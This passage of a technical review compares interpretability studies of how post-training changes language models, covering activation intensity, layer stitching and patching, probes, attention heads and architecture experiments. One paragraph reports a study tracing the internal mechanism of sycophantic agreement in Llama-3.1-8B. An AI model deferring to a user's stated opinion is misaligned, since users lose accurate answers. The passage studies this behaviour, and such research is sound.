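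This comes closer to an explanation than any comparison of released stages. It also suggests that "supervised tuning" is too broad a category to identify a cause, because reinforcing only the model's own correct answers amounts to supervised tuning on text the model wrote. But the test of four methods measured changes in output probabilities and the loss of older skills, not activations. The starting model was also instruction-tuned already, so the results show the effect of further training on a narrow task. A broad first round of tuning on a base model might have different effects.

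Shenfeld and colleagues also found that the share of weights that change during training, one measure of how much a model has changed, can depend on the number format used to store them. Other researchers had reported that reinforcement learning alters only a small share of a model's weights, and Runwal and colleagues found that only about 5% changed by more than 1%. In the models that Shenfeld and colleagues trained, so few weights changed because of bfloat16, a format with so few digits that small updates can disappear in rounding. Training with a more precise format gave the same performance without sparse updates.

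### Larger changes from online reinforcement learning

Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*. They found clear internal changes after online reinforcement learning, in which the model generates new answers as it trains, and weaker or inconsistent changes after DPO.

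They studied connections between blocks. Because the residual stream is a running sum, a block's input $H$ contains the output $O$ of every earlier block. The importance of one such connection is approximately

$$I(O,H) = -\langle \nabla_H \mathcal{L},\, O \rangle$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's loss on its own answer to a math problem. The score estimates how much the loss would rise without that contribution. Zhang and colleagues call the average absolute score "activation intensity". They used problems that both versions of a model had solved with answers of similar length, and analyzed only the first part of each answer.

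The table shows the change in activation intensity on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, for the longest portion of the answers with results for each pair:

| Starting model | Further training | Change in intensity |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math 7B, instruction-tuned | Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | +13% |
| Mistral 7B, supervised | Reinforcement learning (PPO) | +20% |
| Qwen 7B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | +15% |
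| Qwen2.5 7B, supervised | DPO | −1% |

GRPO and PPO are two algorithms for online reinforcement learning. In most of these cases, the scores also became more varied across connections and less concentrated in a few very strong ones. DPO also reduced that concentration, so it differed from the other methods on only some of the measures.

Only one pair uses DPO, and no other pair starts from the same model, so the contrast could come from the Qwen2.5 model or its earlier training rather than the objective. The reinforcement learning results also vary more than the table shows. On college-level problems, intensity in DeepSeek-Math rose by only 2% at the longest cutoff and fell slightly at the shorter ones.

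To test the role of sampling, Zhang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with reinforcement learning at two temperatures, which control how random the generated answers are. At the lower temperature, intensity rose more during the middle of training and accuracy on GSM8K reached 51.2%, compared with about 36.5% at the higher one. They interpret this as evidence that the internal changes drive the improvement, but temperature could have affected both separately. The experiment does show that one objective can produce different internal changes from the same starting model, depending on the sampling temperature.

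### How both results can hold

Part of the apparent conflict comes from what each study compares. Shenfeld and colleagues compare the activations of models trained with reinforcement learning and models trained with supervised tuning, whereas Zhang and colleagues start from supervised models and compare reinforcement learning with DPO. Reinforcement learning could change a model less than supervised tuning but more than DPO. SimPO is harder to reconcile with this explanation because it is a preference method but moved output probabilities about as far as supervised tuning did. However, the SimPO model was trained on another model's answers, while the Qwen2.5 model in the circuit study went through an iterative form of DPO that may have refreshed its data during training.

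The measures also respond to different changes. CKA ignores overall scale, so it would still be 1 if every activation grew by 15%. An importance score multiplies an activation by a gradient, and the gradient depends on how confident the model is. Suppose a block adds 1 to the logit of the model's chosen word (the word's score before conversion to a probability). If the word has probability $p$, the block's importance is $1 - p$. Lowering $p$ from 0.90 to 0.88 raises the importance from 0.10 to 0.12, an increase of 20%, though the block's output is the same. "Activation intensity" can therefore rise without any activation becoming larger.

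For a similar reason, reinforcement learning could lower effective rank while CKA stays near 1. Suppose a model has half its variance in one direction and the rest spread evenly over 1,000 others. If training removes 500 of the small directions and doubles the variance of the other 500, RankMe falls from 63 to 45, but CKA between the two versions is about 0.9995 because it gives most of its weight to the one large direction. The small directions can still matter. When Li and colleagues removed the ten largest directions from OLMo 2 7B's activations, accuracy on a science quiz barely changed (0.970 to 0.966), but keeping only those ten lowered it to 0.155.

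The text also differed between the studies. Shenfeld and colleagues gave every model the same Wikipedia paragraphs, on which training in math or science might have little effect. Zhang and colleagues used each model's own answers to math problems, so their scores reflect changes in the wording of the answers as well as changes in the weights. The models that Shenfeld and colleagues trained from one checkpoint, using four methods, would allow a more direct test. Computing CKA, effective rank and importance scores for each of these models on identical math solutions would show whether the disagreement comes from the training methods or from the measurements.

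## Layers and activations swapped between base and tuned models

A tuned model starts from its base model's weights, so researchers can often swap layers or activations between the two and still get a working network, which normally wouldn't be possible between model families. In model stitching, they join the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of the other. In activation patching across checkpoints, they run both models on the same prompt and overwrite some of one model's activations with the other's. Stitching at a given layer is equivalent to patching every token's activation at that layer.

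Unlike probes, swaps can test whether a model uses the information in its activations. If a base model gives the tuned model's answers when the tuned model's activations replace its own at certain tokens, the difference between the two sets of activations is enough to change the answer. *KV-Cache Patching* (2026) swapped the key-value cache, which stores the vectors that later tokens use to attend to earlier ones. Across three models and 12 tasks, moving the cache from a fine-tuned model into its base could transfer the new behavior, and the reverse swap could remove it. A few token positions accounted for most of the effect.

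The drawback is that nobody trained the resulting hybrid, so it may behave in ways that neither parent does.

### Representation and readout

Several swap studies test whether post-training changes a model's representations or only its readout, the computation that turns those representations into an answer. This question is closely related to the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Chunting Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023. It holds that a model learns what it knows in pretraining, and that post-training mainly teaches it what format and style to respond in. If so, post-training should leave most representations intact and change the readout.

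*Represented but misread* cites behavioral evidence for and against the view that post-training teaches only format and style. A suitable prompt or a few well-chosen examples can make a base model behave much like a tuned one. But other researchers found that the gains from post-training keep growing as developers add fine-tuning data, which is harder to explain on that view.

### The four-cell test

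Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, tested whether changes in a tuned model's late layers depend on changes in its earlier ones. This is Yifan Zhou, who did not propose the hypothesis above. Let $U_B$ and $U_T$ be the activations that the earlier layers of the base and tuned models produce for the same text. Let $L_B$ and $L_T$ be the late layers, which start about 60% of the way through the network. For each of the four combinations, Zhou computed

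$$Y(U,L) = \text{logit}(t^+) - \text{logit}(t^-)$$

Here $t^+$ is the tuned model's preferred next token and $t^-$ is the base model's. Zhou found them by having both models continue the same plain prompt until their preferred tokens first differed.

Replacing the base model's late layers with the tuned ones has one effect after the base model's earlier layers and another after the tuned model's:

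$$\Delta_B = Y(U_B, L_T) - Y(U_B, L_B), \qquad \Delta_T = Y(U_T, L_T) - Y(U_T, L_B)$$

The difference between these effects is the interaction, $C = \Delta_T - \Delta_B$. Rearranging the definitions shows what it measures:

$$Y(U_T, L_T) - Y(U_B, L_B) = \Delta_B + \left[Y(U_T, L_B) - Y(U_B, L_B)\right] + C$$

The total difference between the models is the effect of the tuned late layers alone, plus the effect of the tuned earlier layers alone, plus an extra effect $C$ that appears only when both are present.

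If tuning had left the earlier activations unchanged, $U_T$ would equal $U_B$ and $C$ would be exactly zero. A clearly nonzero value therefore shows that the earlier activations changed in a way that matters to the late layers. However, a value of zero doesn't show that they stayed the same. Suppose that the late layers simply compute a weighted sum $w \cdot u$ of an activation $u$. Then

$$C = (w_T - w_B) \cdot (u_T - u_B)$$

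If tuning changes the representation $u$ from $(1,0)$ to $(1,2)$ and the readout $w$ from $(1,0)$ to $(3,0)$, $C$ is 0 because the two changes are along different coordinates. If $w$ changes to $(3,1)$ instead, $C$ is 2.

OpenMath2, a version of Llama-3.1-8B tuned on math, is a real example of a near-zero interaction. On math prompts, its late layers raised $Y$ by 3.43 logits when they followed the base model's earlier layers and by 3.28 when they followed its own. The late layers' math training works about equally well on activations from the base model.

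### Seven tuned versions of one base model

Zhou applied the test to seven tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, using the same 1,400 prompts and the same division at layer 19 of 32:

| Tuned version | Interaction $C$ (logits) |
|---|---|
| OpenMath2 | −0.54 |
| Tülu 3, supervised | +0.46 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled | +1.39 |
| Meta's Instruct | +1.57 |
| Hermes 3 | +1.65 |
| Tülu 3, after DPO | +1.73 |
| Tülu 3, final | +2.20 |

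All seven models have the same architecture and pretraining, so neither can explain the spread of 2.7 logits. Zhou also tested pairs of base and instruction-tuned models from five families on a different set of 600 prompts. The interaction was positive in all five families, ranging from 1.25 logits in Llama 3.1 8B to 2.53 in Mistral 7B. This range of 1.3 logits is about half the spread among tuned versions of a single network, so it is not evidence of an architecture effect.

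Further training alone doesn't produce a large interaction. When Zhou continued training the same Llama base, the interaction on the common prompts was −0.002 for the version trained on code and +0.018 for the one trained on biomedical text. But the biomedical version reached +0.28 on biomedical prompts, so the interaction also depends on the prompts. The largest increase in the Tülu series came with DPO, whereas other stage-by-stage studies found that many changes came with supervised tuning.

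The seven values are not perfectly comparable. Each comes from the tokens where that version first disagreed with the base model, so the values are based on different token choices. A tuned model with more extreme logits would also get a larger value, even if its late layers depended on its earlier ones to the same degree.

Zhou's checks on the five families make several technical explanations for the interaction unlikely. Aligning the two models' activations with a Procrustes rotation barely changed the average interaction (1.609 to 1.615). The average stayed positive wherever Zhou divided the network, from 40% of its depth to the last block. At randomly chosen later disagreements, the interaction was 56% as large as at the first disagreement, so the main figures probably overstate its typical size. The effect was still large enough to change predictions. With the tuned late layers inserted,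 the tuned model's token was the top choice in 22% of cases when those layers received the base model's activations and in 51% when they received the tuned model's.

### Changing only how a format is requested

Released models differ in data, objective and length of training, so Zhou ran a controlled experiment on two base models. Zhou used LoRA to fine-tune each one to answer short problems in one of four formats: plain text, JSON, XML or reversed text. In one condition, the prompt specified the format with an ordinary instruction; in the other, it used a meaningless code such as "::DAX::", which the model had to learn. The problems, target answers and training settings were the same in both conditions.

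| Base model | Training seed | $C$, ordinary instruction | $C$, new code | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60 | +0.83 | +3.88 | +3.05 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61 | +0.37 | +9.87 | +9.50 |
| Qwen3-4B | 62 | +1.58 | +5.71 | +4.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60 | −4.55 | −2.45 | +2.09 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61 | −6.22 | −2.50 | +3.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62 | −3.82 | +2.91 | +6.73 |

The codes raised the interaction by an average of 5.56 logits in Qwen and 4.18 in Llama. All the models used the requested format at least 99.8% of the time, and the total size of the weight changes was similar in both conditions. Zhou suggests that an ordinary instruction already evokes the right format in the base model's earlier layers. A new code would not, so the late layers would depend more on what the earlier layers learned during fine-tuning.

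The direction of the shift is more certain than its size. The scores compare the target token with an alternative. Zhou changed how to choose that alternative after an initial analysis, because the first method had picked different alternatives in the two conditions. The shift in Qwen falls to 2.15 (confidence interval 0.06 to 5.05) when the score uses only the target token's logit.

The two base models also responded differently to the same task. With ordinary instructions, the average interaction was +0.92 in Qwen and −4.86 in Llama, a gap about as large as the effect of the codes. A negative value means that the tuned late layers help less after the tuned earlier layers than after the base model's earlier layers. That could happen if the tuned earlier layers already provide most of the benefit. Differences in developers' post-training recipes can't explain the gap, since Zhou trained both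 models. Zhou calls the absolute values architecture-dependent, but the base models also differ in size, pretraining data and perhaps the scale of their logits.

The experiment covers two base models and one simple task, and measures a single next token. It shows that tuning can divide the same behavior between layers in different ways, even when the target answers are identical.

### Judging who wrote a text

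Laubrock, in *Represented but misread*, tested six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their tuned versions. The main task was to judge whether a person or an AI had written a German text. The texts were chat messages, newspaper segments and summaries of textbook chapters. Laubrock measured how strongly each model preferred the answer "AI" to "human" and converted the resulting AUC to a sensitivity score:

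$$d' = \sqrt{2}\;\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC})$$

Guessing gives a score of 0, and a score of 1 corresponds to an AUC of 0.76. A negative score means the model tends to rank the human texts as more AI-like than the AI texts.

Linear probes separated the two kinds of text well, with a median $d'$ of 1.35 for chats, 2.66 for newspaper segments and 3.70 for textbook summaries. The models' own answers often had a $d'$ near zero or below. Given the same plain prompt, the tuned model had a lower $d'$ than its base in 14 of 18 comparisons. The average change was −0.34 (95% interval −0.56 to −0.11). In Gemma 3 12B, for example, $d'$ on the textbook summaries fell from 1.64 to 0.68 (AUC from 0.88 to 0.68).

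Results varied a lot around the average, and only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a decrease with all three prompts that Laubrock tried. The scores also reflect graded preferences more than actual choices, because in 23 of 36 conditions a model gave the same answer to over 95% of the texts.

A classifier that used only word frequencies scored 1.73 on the chats, more than the median probe, so the gap between probes and answers doesn't show that the models had a sophisticated understanding of authorship. The models had access to simple cues in the wording but didn't use them properly when they answered.

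### Swaps by layer and by token

To find where the change arose, Laubrock combined layers from the base and supervised versions of two models, OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B. On the textbook summaries, Apertus scored 0.43 before supervised tuning and −0.04 after. A hybrid with the first 8 of its 32 layers from the base and the rest from the supervised version scored 0.59. The reverse hybrid, with the first 8 layers from the supervised version, scored −0.50 even though its other 24 layers came from the base. In OLMo 2, the first six supervised layers were enough to produce the full decline.

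Late layers often show the largest differences in activations, but here the early layers' weights carried the change in behavior.

The evidence from the hybrids has limits. Ten of the 36 scored reliably outside the range of their two parents on the authorship task. The same kind of hybrid behaved normally on a test of factual statements, but scores on that control were far from chance, while the authorship scores were close to chance and easier to disturb. On the chats, early base layers could remove the effect of tuning, but the first eight supervised layers couldn't produce it.

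Laubrock also patched activations at selected tokens. At layer 16, swapping activations at the text's tokens had almost no effect. Giving the supervised Apertus the base model's activations at the tokens of the question that followed raised its score from −0.04 to 0.41, and the reverse swap lowered the base model's score from 0.43 to −0.42. OLMo 2 showed the same pattern.

By itself, this doesn't show that the model's representation of the text was unchanged. By layer 16, the activations at the question's tokens already contain information from the text, so they could carry the effects of a change to the text's representation in lower layers. When Laubrock repeated the patching at lower layers, the text's activations carried roughly a fifth to two-thirds of the difference in Apertus, but none of it in OLMo 2.

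Probes gave similar results. At the text's tokens, probes transferred between the base and final versions with an average loss of at most 0.15 in $d'$. This is weak evidence for the newspaper and textbook texts, where most probes were already at the maximum, but the loss stayed within this range for the chats too. At the last token of the prompt, the average loss was between 0.7 and 1.9 in the upper third of the network. In four of the six families, even refitted probes did worse there on at least one set of texts after tuning than before, so some of the information had become harder to decode.

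### Negated statements

Post-training had the opposite effect on a second task, judging whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" are true. Probes were at or near the maximum $d'$ of 4.54 in every version of every model, but the answers varied widely:

| Model | Base answers ($d'$) | Tuned answers ($d'$) |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 3.46 |
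| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 |

Qwen3 and Apertus both reach the maximum after tuning, but their base models are at opposite ends of the table. Laubrock suggests that the Qwen3 and OLMo 3 base models do well because their pretraining included instruction-like data. That can't be the whole explanation, since the data pool for OLMo 2's mid-training also included the Flan instruction dataset. The Gemma base models' scores are less certain because these models assigned only 18–32% of their probability to the two answer words.

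Another probe, which Laubrock trained on simple statements without "not" and then applied to the negated ones, suggests what went wrong in the base models. In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, it ranked false negated statements above true ones ($d'$ of −1.28 and −1.43). Its direction apparently tracked whether the city and country belonged together and ignored the negation. After supervised tuning, a probe trained in the same way scored +0.69 and +3.05. The refitted probes did not show this change because their scores had stayed at the maximum throughout.

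The patching results also show that the representation of the statements themselves changed. Patching the supervised OLMo 2's activations at the statement's tokens into layer 12 of the base model transferred 82% of the improvement. These activations still transferred 75% when the statement came before the question and they could not contain information about the task. Supervised tuning had therefore changed how OLMo 2 encodes a negated statement, and the base model's upper layers could already use the improved encoding correctly. The statement's activations transferred at most 45% of the improvement to the base model in Gemma 3 12B, 23% in Apertus and 19% in Gemma 3 4B. From about the middle of the network onward, the tokens after the statement carried most or all of the improvement in all four models.

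### Adding two thousand labels

Laubrock then tested whether training data could determine how a model reads out authorship by fine-tuning the OLMo 2 7B base model on 20,000 conversations from its original supervised mixture. Some versions were also trained on 1,994 authorship judgments about German news texts, with either correct or random labels.

| Test texts | No added judgments ($d'$) | Correct labels ($d'$) | Random labels ($d'$) |
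|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out news | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.13 |
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Chats | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.21 |

Learning from correct labels greatly improved the models' answers on news and textbooks but made them worse than chance on chats. The cues that distinguish AI from human writing in news partly reverse in chat messages. A probe trained on news in the untuned base model also ranked the chats the wrong way round. Its scores correlated at 0.68 with the answers of models that learned from correct labels, compared with 0.04 for models that learned from random labels.

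Probes on the text's tokens transferred almost without loss between the base and fine-tuned models. A refitted probe at the last token decoded the authorship of chats about as well as before fine-tuning (1.32 against 1.42), even though the model's answers had become worse than guessing. This is the study's clearest evidence of a change in readout, because the researcher controlled the training data. It doesn't explain why official post-training lowers sensitivity to authorship, since the decline did not appear when no judgments were added.

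The result also matters for comparisons between model families, because a few thousand examples in one developer's tuning mixture could make its model look much better or worse at a task than another developer's model with the same representation. In OLMo 2's full mixture, Laubrock found 2,685 requests to judge whether statements were true or false but none to judge authorship, which fits the direction of both effects.

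### The same attention heads before and after tuning

Other studies compare attention heads, the parallel units that make up each layer's attention. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a prompt contradicts a fact the model knows. The prompt might state that Lionel Messi plays basketball and then ask the model to complete a sentence about his sport. Base models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families followed the false statement in 65–87% of cases, and their tuned versions did so in 22–37%. When a longer, more convincing passage made the same claim, both base and tuned models nearly always followed it.

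The researchers ranked the heads by how strongly small changes in their output would move the model between the two answers. In each family, eight or nine of the ten most important heads were the same before and after tuning. In the base models, disabling the five heads that contributed most to following the prompt lowered the rate of following it by 0.31 to 0.83, while disabling random heads in the same part of the network had almost no effect. The drop was smaller in the tuned models (0.10 to 0.34), partly because they followed the prompt less often to begin with.

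Pandere and colleagues conclude that tuning adjusts the strength of existing heads ("gating") rather than replacing them. Their evidence that the same heads matter is good, but the connections between components overlapped less. Qwen's 50 strongest connections had an overlap of only 0.39, where 1 would mean identical sets. They didn't swap activations between checkpoints, so any difference in how the heads behave could come from changes in the heads' own weights or in the inputs they receive from earlier layers.

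*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* compares Llama-3.1-8B with its base version and locates the change more precisely. Heads from layer 17 onward retrieve the answer, and their effects were almost the same in both versions (regression slope 1.01). Earlier heads carry the user's opinion, and their slope was 1.33. The ten strongest early heads in the tuned model had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. Choosing the heads by their strength in the tuned model probably exaggerates that increase, but the slope doesn't depend on this choice. The chat template could also account for some of the increase. Either way, the change affects the information that reaches the answer-retrieving heads, which themselves work much as before.

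*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern for moral content. Tuning changed the total size of the heads' effects on moral prompts but hardly changed each head's share of the total. The total fell by 46% in Qwen2.5-3B and rose by 20% in Qwen2.5-14B, so the direction of a tuning effect can differ within one model family.

*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) provides the missing swap for a related behavior, following a suggested answer in a multiple-choice question. In two open post-training pipelines, the researchers swapped attention in six middle layers between the checkpoints before and after the final reinforcement learning stage. Each checkpoint moved most of the way toward the other's tendency to follow the suggestion. The attention heads responsible already existed after pretraining, which supports the idea that later training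 adjusts how strongly a model uses them. But the swap covers only one late stage of tuning, and the researchers note that training may have changed these heads in other ways.

### Moral framing

In *Decoded but Unused* (2026), Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz tested how the description of an event affects a model's moral judgment. They wrote sympathetic and condemning versions of 100 dilemmas from *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones* and gave them to the base and tuned versions of Gemma 3 4B. Probes distinguished the two framings with 0.92 accuracy in the base model and 0.97 in the tuned one. But switching from the condemning to the sympathetic version moved the base model's preference for "Yes" over "No" by only 0.04 logits, compared with 12.18 in the tuned model.

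They then measured whether the framing direction lined up with the output:

$$\rho_l = \cos\left(\delta_{\text{frame},l},\; \delta_{\text{judge}}\right)$$

$\delta_{\text{frame},l}$ is the average activation at layer $l$ for sympathetic texts minus the average for condemning ones, and $\delta_{\text{judge}}$ is the difference between the model's output weights for "Yes" and "No". At layer 25 of 34, the alignment between them, $\rho$, was 0.04 in the base model and 0.31 in the tuned one. Neutralizing the ten heads that contributed most to this alignment reduced the tuned model's shift from 12.18 to 5.04 logits.

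Konrad and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning changes how the model reads out the framing, not whether the model represents it, but the result can be read in other ways. The base model may not have been answering the question at all, since the same model put only about a fifth of its probability on the answer words in Laubrock's test of negated statements. The probes could also have relied on wording, since their accuracy was at least 0.85 at every layer, including the earliest. And if tuning turned the framing direction toward the output, it changed how the model represents framing.

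The study also reports a shift in ten tuned models from three families, ranging from 3.60 logits in Llama-3.1-8B to 17.75 in Qwen-2.5-32B. It compares only Gemma 3 4B with its base model, so the cause of the differences between families is unknown. The patching experiments compare framings within the tuned model and don't swap anything between checkpoints.

### How much of the change is in the readout

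These studies give good support to one version of the readout view. In most cases, a property that a probe can decode from a tuned model could already be decoded from its base model, even when the two models gave very different answers. The added labels show that training can reverse a model's answers without removing this information.

The evidence that base and tuned models share the same representation is weaker if "the same representation" means the same direction. Du and colleagues found that truth probes often transfer from base to tuned models, but in OLMo 2 and Apertus the truth direction handled negation only after supervised tuning. The framing direction in Gemma 3 4B also changed between the base and tuned models.

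Base and tuned activations are often not interchangeable. The positive interactions in all five of Zhou's model families show that the late layers benefit from changes in earlier activations. Some of those changes may be at the tokens of a question or instruction, where a model prepares its answer, so they don't necessarily affect how it represents the text. In OLMo 2, however, the swaps showed that most of the improvement on negation came from activations at the statement itself. *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* also reports that supervised fine-tuning reshapes a set of directions for moral endorsement that exists in base models.

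"Readout" is also easy to confuse with "late layers". The decline in authorship judgments came from the early layers' weights, and in the sycophancy study, early heads changed more than late ones. Lu and colleagues found a ten-layer gap inside tuned models, but this gap doesn't show which layers tuning changed.

The results support the superficial alignment hypothesis's claim that much of the relevant information exists before post-training, but not the idea that the changes are confined to style or to the last steps of processing. They are also a limited test of whether post-training adds knowledge, because most tasks involved properties that base models could already represent. Testing that would require facts or skills that probes cannot find in the base model but that appear after tuning.

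Swaps within a matched pair can't measure an effect of architecture, because both halves of every hybrid have the same design.

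## Experiments that vary the architecture

Released model families usually differ in data and training recipe as well as architecture. To come closer to isolating the effect of architecture, some studies give many existing networks the same further training, and others train new networks on the same data.

### The same fine-tuning on fifteen models

Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned 15 models across 240 runs and measured where their activations changed. Most of the results come from nine small models. Three are BERT-style encoders, in which each token can attend to the whole text. Four are decoders, in which each token attends only to earlier ones, as in Llama and Qwen. The last two are Mamba and RWKV, a recurrent network. The other six of the 15 models are larger versions of two of the decoders, OPT and Pythia.

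Each run trained the model on Wikipedia sentences with a single objective. Some runs kept the model's original pretraining objective or trained it to fill in missing spans of text. Others used one of two contrastive objectives, SimCSE or Barlow Twins, which train the model's sentence vectors instead of its word predictions.

Billa ran 290 texts through each model before and after fine-tuning and averaged the activations over tokens. At seven relative depths $d$, Billa then computed the Procrustes distance $\Delta(d)$ between the two sets, after scaling both to the same size, and fitted a line:

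$$\Delta(d) = \alpha d + \beta$$

A positive slope $\alpha$ means that change tends to grow toward the output. The slope was positive in 189 of the 190 runs with ordinary updates, including those on Mamba and RWKV. The late changes that other studies found in released transformer pairs are therefore not unique to transformers.

The count of 189 overstates how uniform the pattern is. The 190 runs cover five training setups, and two of these favor late change by design, because one froze the lower half of the network and the other gave lower layers smaller learning rates. A positive slope also doesn't mean that the last layer changed most. When Billa trained Pythia-160m with SimCSE, the fitted slope was 0.42, but the distance rose from 0.13 near the input to about 1.2 in the middle of the network, then fell to 0.57 at the last layer.

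### Equalizing the weight updates

Late layers might change more simply because they receive larger weight updates. To test this, Billa rescaled every layer's update $\Delta W_l$ after each training step:

$$W_l \leftarrow W_l + \tau\,\frac{\|W_l\|}{\|\Delta W_l\|}\,\Delta W_l, \qquad \tau = 0.001$$

Every layer's weights then move by 0.1% of their own size, in the direction of the optimizer's update. Suppose two layers both have weights of size 50. If the optimizer would move one by 0.2 and the other by 0.01, the control moves both by 0.05.

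Billa applied the control to five transformers with two kinds of block. In a sequential block, the feed-forward network reads the output of attention. In a parallel block, both read the same input, and the block adds their outputs together. The table shows the slopes with equalized updates:

| Model | Block | Original objective | Missing spans | SimCSE | Barlow Twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Sequential | 0.238 | 0.239 | 0.668 | 0.666 |
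| OPT-125m | Sequential | 0.296 | 0.385 | −0.233 | 0.348 |
| GPT-2 medium | Sequential | 0.605 | 0.595 | −0.006 | 0.384 |
| Pythia-160m | Parallel | 0.000 | 0.018 | −0.106 | −0.236 |
| CodeGen-350M | Parallel | 0.160 | 0.162 | −0.146 | −0.159 |

Billa counts the slope as surviving in 10 of 12 sequential cases and 2 of 8 parallel ones, treating Pythia's 0.018 as zero. Four of the sequential cases come from BERT, which also differs from the other models in its attention and pretraining objective. Among decoders alone, the slope survived in 6 of 8 sequential cases and 2 of 8 parallel ones. The objective mattered about as much as the block type, since the slope survived in only 2 of 8 contrastive runs in the four decoders.

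A slope near zero can also mean that the whole network changed a great deal. In GPT-2's SimCSE run with equalized updates, the distance was between 0.97 and 1.13 at every depth, out of a maximum of about 1.41. Billa suggests that contrastive objectives send almost no training signal to a decoder's early layers, so equalizing the updates amplifies mostly noise there.

The control also changed some models more than others, although Billa chose $\tau$ to keep the total change similar to that in ordinary training. When the models continued their original objective, the control raised the average distance about fivefold in Pythia (from 0.14 to 0.71) but only two- to threefold in BERT, OPT and GPT-2. This larger overall change may partly explain Pythia's lower slope.

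Billa interprets a surviving slope as a sign of depth structure that doesn't depend on the size of the updates. But changes accumulate from layer to layer, so small changes of equal size could produce a positive slope even if the late layers had no special role.

The difference between block types did not hold at a larger scale. Billa repeated the control on one larger model of each type, using next-word prediction:

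| Family | Block | Slope, small model | Slope, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | Sequential | 0.296 (125M) | 0.099 (1.3B) |
| Pythia | Parallel | 0.000 (160M) | 0.265 (1.4B) |

The gap narrowed, as Billa says, and also reversed, with OPT leading by 0.296 at the small size and trailing by 0.166 at the larger one. With one run per model, this can't establish a trend, but it is good evidence that block type alone doesn't determine the slope. The two families also differ in pretraining, and Billa notes that a causal claim would require models that differ only in their blocks.

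### How the changes spread through the network

Billa also measured the last layer's share of the total change, summed over the seven depths. With change measured as 1 minus CKA, the share was 98–100% in GPT-2 and OPT, 69% in Mamba, 57% in RWKV, and 47–56% in Pythia and CodeGen. The share varied much more between models than between objectives, so Billa concludes that architecture determines how widely the change spreads across layers.

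The size of these differences depends on the measure. Billa's tables also give Procrustes distances, which lead to lower shares. The figures below are for runs that continued each model's original objective:

| Model | Last layer's share, CKA | Last layer's share, Procrustes |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-125m | 100% | 56% |
| GPT-2 medium | 99% | 62% |
| Pythia-160m | 59% | 28% |
| BERT-base | 44% | 27% |

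OPT and GPT-2 still change more in the final layers, but nearly half of OPT's change now falls in earlier layers. CKA may have missed the changes in those layers because it mostly reflects the directions with the highest variance.

The objective, in contrast, was related to how steeply change rose with depth. Before fine-tuning each model, Billa measured how much each objective's training signal at the last layer differed from the original objective's. In eight of nine models, objectives that differed more tended to produce steeper slopes. The evidence is limited because each model had only four or five objectives and all the models used the same training text. Still, changing only the objective moved GPT-2's average slope from 0.42 to 0.87, so different tuning objectives alone could produce a gap of this size.

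One comparison within the study comes closer to isolating architecture. Hoang, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures*, note that the developers of Pythia and Mamba both pretrained on the Pile, a public collection of text. Billa then gave both models the same fine-tuning, which produced these average slopes:

| Objective | Pythia-160m | Mamba-130m |
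|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction | 0.119 | 0.395 |
| Missing spans | 0.165 | 0.407 |
| Barlow Twins | 0.287 | 0.669 |
| SimCSE | 0.361 | 0.622 |

Mamba's slope was steeper for every objective, so the same further training can affect two networks differently even when they learned from the same text. The design of the layers is a plausible cause, but Mamba also has 24 layers to Pythia's 12, and the developers may have used different training settings. Mamba barely learned to fill in missing spans, so that row is weak evidence.

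None of the 240 runs used instruction tuning, preference optimization or reinforcement learning. The study supports the idea that a tuning effect can depend on the network, but it doesn't measure how large that dependence is for chat models.

### Encoders and decoders with the same training data

In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) trained Ettin, a suite of paired encoders and decoders at six sizes from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. The two models in each pair have the same depth, width and number of attention heads, and were trained from scratch on the same data, up to 2 trillion tokens. The encoder attends to the whole text and learns to fill in masked words, while the decoder attends only to earlier tokens and learns to predict the next one.

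Ettin still varies architecture and training together, because its models differ in both attention pattern, which is part of the architecture, and objective, which is part of training. The two are hard to separate because a network that could attend to the next word while learning to predict it could just copy it. A network with left-to-right attention could learn to fill in masked words, but Ettin doesn't include one trained that way from the start.

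The encoders did better at classification and retrieval, and the decoders at generating text. On MNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, the 150M encoder scored 89.2 and the 400M decoder scored 88.2. Differences in data can't explain this gap, but the attention pattern or the objective could.

Weller and colleagues then trained each finished encoder on the decoder objective, and each finished decoder on the encoder objective, for another 50 billion tokens, or about a third as many for the 1B models. On MNLI, the converted decoders scored close to the original decoders. They improved more on retrieval, where the converted 400M decoder scored 41.4, compared with 42.2 for the original encoder. A converted 1B encoder scored 18.9 on school math problems, compared with 32.0 for the original decoder, but it scored 37.0 on a set of multiple-choice questions,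 compared with the decoder's 27.0.

A converted model and an original one perform differently even after training on the same final objective, so a model's early training can have lasting effects. These effects may not be permanent, because the conversion used only 50 billion tokens, 2.5% of the 2 trillion used in the original training. Weller and colleagues also cite a study with about 100 billion tokens of pretraining, in which switching from next-word prediction to masked-word prediction partway through usually worked better than predicting masked words throughout.

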